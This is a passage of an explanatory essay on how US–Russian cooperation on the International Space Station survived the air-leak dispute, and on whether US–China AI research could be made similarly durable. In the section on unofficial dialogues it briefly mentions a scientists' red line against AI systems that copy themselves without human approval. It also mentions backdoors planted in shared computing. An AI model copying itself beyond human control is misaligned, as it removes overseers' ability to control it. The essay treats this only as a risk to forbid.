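The public statements about the 2030 date came mainly from Russia. The office of Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said the two countries had worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030. Isaacman said the extension talks had also covered technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations. His remark confirms that the two sides discussed an extension, but it does not confirm the terms Bakanov announced. NASA had less to announce because 2030 had been its own target since the end of 2021. Russia had eventually accepted the American date, as it did in 2015.

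The date may move again. *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure* (Turner, 2026) reports that NASA and Congress plan to keep the station until at least 2032. Bakanov said in October 2026 that the partners might sink it in 2031 or 2032.

The United States and Russia have kept the station, but they have mostly extended their existing cooperation and have not revived the wider partnership. The Associated Press noted in July that plans for Russia to join Artemis, NASA's Moon programme, had failed, and that Roscosmos was working with China on a lunar mission instead.

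### The dispute over the air leaks

The most serious recent disagreement on the station has been about hull cracks in a short tunnel known by its Russian initials, PrK. The tunnel connects Zvezda, the main Russian module, to a docking port at the back of the station. Cargo ships use that port to refuel the Russian segment and raise the station's orbit, so Russia could not simply abandon it.

Roscosmos has been trying to stop the station's air leaks since 2019. Cosmonauts found the first crack, about 4 cm long, in October 2020 and sealed it, but air kept escaping. By February 2024 the station was losing a little over two pounds of air a day, twice the earlier rate, and the leak peaked at 3.7 pounds (1.7 kg) a day that April. NASA then gave the problem its highest risk rating, according to *After Years of Air Leaks* (Rabie, 2026).

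Even at its peak, the leak took only a small fraction of the station's air each day, and cargo ships could replace what was lost. NASA was more worried that a crack might suddenly grow. The Americans and Russians could not agree on how likely that was or what was causing the cracks. In November 2024 Bob Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, said that the Russians thought it was safe to continue and the Americans thought it was unsafe, but neither side could prove its case to the other.

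In June 2025 new pressure readings wrongly suggested that the cracks were finally sealed. In the week of 1 June 2026, while cosmonauts were unloading a Progress cargo ship, the leak doubled from about one pound a day to two. NASA said the increase happened during that week, while an unnamed NASA official dated it to Friday 5 June in a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post as *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026).

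Roscosmos found two suspected leaks and quickly sealed one. To reach the other, it told two cosmonauts to saw off a bracket. NASA objected that this could increase the risk to the surrounding structure. Just after 9 a.m. Eastern time on 5 June, NASA ordered five people into the docked Crew Dragon to prepare for a possible evacuation. They were the four who had arrived on it, including the cosmonaut Andrei Fedyaev, and NASA's Chris Williams, who had come on a Soyuz.

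They stayed there for roughly two hours, according to Reuters, or closer to an hour and a half if the alert ended at around 10:30 a.m., as Spaceflight Now reported. Roscosmos had paused the cutting to take more measurements, and NASA said that it "strongly supported that decision" (quoted in Axios, *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking*, 2026). Roscosmos said throughout that the crew was in no danger.

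NASA could not stop the repair, because Russia controls its own modules. NASA could only object and move its crew to safety, and this time Roscosmos stopped. The two agencies' dependence on each other aboard the station had not led them to agree about the risk in nearly seven years, but it probably gave Roscosmos a reason to listen, because an evacuation would have left two cosmonauts to manage both segments.

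Cosmonauts later applied patches, and in early August Weigel said NASA had seen no leak since, iXBT reported. But in late October the journalist Anatoly Zak reported that Roscosmos would keep the hatch to the tunnel permanently closed. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian analyst citing unnamed sources, said NASA had pressed for this. On 29 October Bakanov denied that Russia was mothballing anything, according to the newspaper Kommersant.

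Both accounts may be largely true. Krikalev, now deputy head of Roscosmos, said that the tunnel was being kept at a pressure of 200 to 250 mm of mercury and still worked for refuelling and for raising the orbit. Normal cabin pressure is about 760 mm, so the lower pressure would cut both the leak rate through any remaining crack and the force on the damaged walls to about 30% of normal. People cannot work in the tunnel at that pressure, but propellant lines and engines do not need cabin air, so Russia could close the tunnel to its crew and keep the functions that the station needs.

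The crew was to test this arrangement with the next Progress, due to launch on 24 November, by unloading it through another Russian module, Poisk. By then the war was also limiting what NASA would say about Russian flights. At a briefing the day before, a NASA manager declined to give the launch time and referred reporters to Roscosmos, according to GeekWeek's *Rosyjski robot humanoidalny leci na ISS* (2026). The Polish site linked this to tighter Russian security after drone attacks on another launch site, Plesetsk. NASA had covered the previous Progress flight, in September, as usual.

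## Whether US–China AI research could last in the same way

In May 2026 the economist Stephen Roach, in *From Russia With Love*, proposed the station as a model for scientific work between the United States and China, including work on artificial intelligence. He argues that the partnership lasted because its designers made each side depend on the other, and he would copy three of its features:

- physical interdependence, such as the split between Russian thrusters and American solar power
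- joint work at the operating level, where crews and controllers become one team
- high break-up costs, meaning that a partner loses a lot by leaving.

For AI, he suggests joint laboratories, shared infrastructure and shared datasets.

Roach's account of the station needs two corrections before anyone applies it to AI. He attributes its survival partly to "sunk costs", but money already spent is gone whether a partner stays or leaves, so only future losses deter it from leaving. He also says joint operations were free of nationalistic bias, but the cosmonauts' separatist flags in 2022 show that politics did reach the crew.

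### What AI partners would need from each other

AI research has so far not made either country depend on the other as the station's Russian segment depends, hour by hour, on American electricity. It needs chips, electricity, data and researchers, and both countries have all of these, though in unequal amounts. Roach argues for interdependence on the grounds that AI projects are becoming too large for one country. But American and Chinese companies already train advanced models separately, so sharing the cost would be convenient rather than necessary.

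China depends on the United States for some advanced chips, but a chip keeps working for years after delivery, so the seller cannot switch it off the way NASA could cut the power. Rented computing is more like the station's power supply, because the owner of a data centre can end access at any time. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted both chips and rented computing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. Both governments are therefore reducing the dependence that Roach wants to build, much as the United States reduced its reliance on Soyuz after 2014.

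A pause would also do little immediate harm. If two partners stopped training a model, the computers would sit idle but nobody would be in danger. In this respect, joint AI research looks more like the European–Russian Mars mission that ended in 2022 than the station.

Joint work at the operating level is easier to copy because much of it already exists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent partner and stayed ahead, although Americans wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors. The counts leave out 2023 and 2024, so they mostly cover the years before the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022.

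Companies have also worked in both countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Researchers take what they have learned with them when they leave, whereas Russia could not take the American solar arrays with it if it left the station.

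### What a partner could take when it left

The most detailed plan for a shared project is in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They argue that a race for AI supremacy is dangerous because the country falling behind might attack before its rival gains a permanent military advantage. They think disarmament is unrealistic because it would also mean giving up AI's civilian benefits. But a model is computer code that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost, so the leading country could let the other catch up at once by sharing its best model.

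A simple promise to share AI models would not be credible, because either country could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment into the joint laboratory. It would have to stay the best in the world. It would build one base model, adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

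Because copying a model costs little, the joint laboratory is easy both to join and to leave. A country that left the station would lose the use of it immediately, whereas one that left the laboratory could take the latest model with it and would lose almost nothing at first. It would lose out later if it made slower progress alone.

Suppose the joint laboratory would improve its models by $g_J$ points a year on some scale, and a country working alone would improve its copy by $g_A$. After $T$ years the country is $(g_J-g_A)T$ points behind where it would have been, and its total loss over that time is

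$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_J-g_A)\,T^2$$

If a country progresses 12 points a year with cooperation and 10 alone, then a year after leaving it is two points behind where it would have been, and it has been one point behind on average. These numbers are invented, but for any steady rates the gap starts at zero and grows gradually. If a country expects to progress faster alone, it gains by leaving.

A country could also wait until the partners had jointly paid for an expensive training run, then copy the finished model and leave. Rivals also care about the gap between them, and after a break-up the side with more and better chips would probably pull ahead. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. If he is right, the United States would be more tempted to leave.

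A country might stay slightly ahead of the joint project without openly leaving it, by copying each joint model to a secret laboratory at home and improving it there. Goldstein and Salib's plan therefore depends on neither country having a large hidden stock of chips, and someone would have to verify this.

The break-up of a joint US–China AI laboratory would be less dangerous if both sides kept a current model. The laboratory could be worth having even if it lasted only a few years.

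### Whether shared hardware would restore the break-up cost

Chips, unlike models, cannot be copied, so shared computers could make leaving more expensive. How much more depends on where they are:

- **In one country.** The host could keep everything, and the other partner would lose everything. Only the guest would have a strong reason to stay.
- **Half in each country.** Each partner would keep its own half. Training that had used the whole system would take roughly twice as long on half of it, which is a real loss but one that more chips could repair. Goldstein and Salib's equal division of computing power would work this way if each country's share were on its own territory. It is fair to both sides, but it lowers the break-up cost.
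- **In a third country.** Neither partner could take the computers home, so both would lose access by leaving. They would have to trust the host, though, and the loss would matter only if the shared system were large compared with what they had at home. If it supplied a tenth of a country's AI computing, leaving would cost that country at most a tenth.

The partners could go further and lock the model inside the shared system, so that each could use it but neither could copy it. A country that left would then lose the model too. This comes closest to the station's mutual dependence, but it gives up the free copying that Goldstein and Salib count on to keep the two countries evenly matched. The system would have to withstand attacks from two governments with excellent hackers. Researchers from both countries would also know how they had built the model and could start again at home.

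Bucknall and colleagues consider an international computing cluster for safety research and compare its economies of scale with the station's. They note that partners could more easily detect a rival's progress on a shared system. But they place shared infrastructure among the harder areas for cooperation, because a partner could misuse the computers or install a backdoor that gave it hidden access. A cluster might be worth building for the research it made possible, but it would bind the two countries only if they relied on it for most of their work, which neither government seems likely to accept.

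### Military value and the ban on working with China

AI matters far more to both economies than a space station does. Scott (2025) points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race mainly affected aerospace and telecommunications, while AI is likely to affect every sector and has no set endpoint. A reader replying to Roach similarly argues that the station was a bounded project, while AI is also an industrial platform and a military capability. Werbach (2025) adds in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, are valuable to armies and spies, and he doubts that either country will give them up.

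The space record supports this objection. The United States protected the station from its sanctions but phased out Russian engines for military launches. Goldstein and Salib would answer that AI's military importance is why a race is so dangerous. That is a good reason to want cooperation, but AI's military importance also increases what a country could gain by cheating.

The station also began in a friendly period. Russia joined in 1993, so the record shows that a partnership can survive worsening relations, but not that rivals can start one. Roach traces the cooperation back to a 1972 agreement and the Apollo–Soyuz docking of 1975, both during a thaw in the Cold War. The Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland, when neither country needed the other to keep anything in orbit.

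Rivals have sometimes started smaller projects when relations were worse. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. This is a better precedent than the space station for starting AI cooperation now, though it involved sharing an idea rather than running a project together.

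China's history with NASA is a more direct problem for Roach's argument. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the laws that fund NASA, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically authorises it. Later versions also allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work poses no security risk. China had never been a partner in the International Space Station, and the ban made joining much harder. China built its own station, Tiangong, instead.

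The United States thus kept working with Russia in space while refusing to work with China, another rival. By 2011 the station needed Russian modules and crew ships, so the United States could not easily drop Russia, but it could exclude China without losing much immediately. In AI, too, the United States could do without China. The ban does not cover AI research in general, although the 2011 clause also applied to the White House science office, which helps to set AI policy.

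The station is only one case, and people study it partly because it survived. It cannot show whether mutual dependence, the danger to the crew or Russia's lack of another destination mattered most. The ITER fusion project in France offers a second case, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. It has survived, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. A joint AI laboratory that fell behind in this way would fail at its main purpose, because Goldstein and Salib's plan works only while the laboratory leads the world.

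### Narrower work on AI safety

A more modest reply to these objections is to cooperate only where neither side gives much away. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of safety research and weigh four risks in each. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could also help a rival more than oneself, expose national secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. Training models on human ratings, for example, can carry the first risk because it makes them more useful as well as better behaved.

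| Area | What the partners would do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing a training run used | Learning secrets about the other side's hardware, or planting a flaw that hides cheating |
| Protocols | Agree on safety practices and standards, such as how to report incidents | Pushing standards that favour one country's companies |
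| Infrastructure | Share computers or research software | Misusing the computers or installing backdoors |
| Evaluations | Test what models can do and how safely they behave | Giving a rival techniques that improve its own models, or revealing weaknesses in national defences |

Bucknall and colleagues find verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could reduce the risk of a planted flaw by developing the methods openly and paying people to find bugs. Protocols are safer still, since they mostly contain what both sides already know.

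Evaluations are harder because a good test tries to get the best performance out of a model, and the method used may also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Tests of a model's ability to attack power grids or computer networks could also require details of how a country defends them. The partners could avoid much of this by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers.

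Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas mainly by risk and did not compare how much good each kind of research would do, so the safest area is not necessarily the most useful. Verification looks relatively safe, and it also looks useful because a joint laboratory or any treaty limiting AI would need it.

However, narrow cooperation is much less durable than the station partnership. The partners share little, which makes it safe but also means they lose little by stopping. It could still last, but only if both governments find it cheap and useful.

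### Where US–China cooperation stood in late 2026

The US–China science and technology agreement, the main official framework for joint research, does not include AI. Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979, and after two six-month extensions, the governments renewed it for five years in December 2024. Roach describes the new version as much weaker, because it covers only work between the two governments and leaves out companies, universities and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement therefore gives joint AI research no official support, but does not forbid it.

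Roach wants a binding agreement that does not need renewing every five years. Such an agreement may matter less than he thinks, since cooperation on the station has lasted despite an easy exit clause and short seat-swap agreements.

Unofficial research dialogues have continued through several years of poor US–China relations. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (Yaqi Li, China Focus, 2026) describes twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks produced a glossary of how both countries use AI terms, which the two institutions updated in January 2026. Leading scientists have also met five times since October 2023 in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, participants from both countries agreed on "red lines" for AI, including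 a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

Li attributes the survival of US–China AI research to shared risks, close personal networks and the lack of an international body to assess AI. Private foundations pay for much of the work, so unlike the station, it needs no government budget and costs less to sustain. But governments can ignore the results, and Li says there is no mechanism for adopting the glossary's definitions in American technical standards.

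The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI again. Under President Biden, they held one dedicated AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two sides agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of safety talks. Former American officials told him that the talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses.

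The first of these talks was held in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describe the agreement in almost the same terms, and both include a commitment to another round by the end of November.

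The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That would involve evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the riskier areas. The incident channel fits their advice better, but it needs a shared definition of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

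Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He insisted that competition would not affect this agreement.

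These are commitments to talk, warn each other and accept similar limits. None of them sets up joint research, and either country could drop them without losing any chips or AI models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
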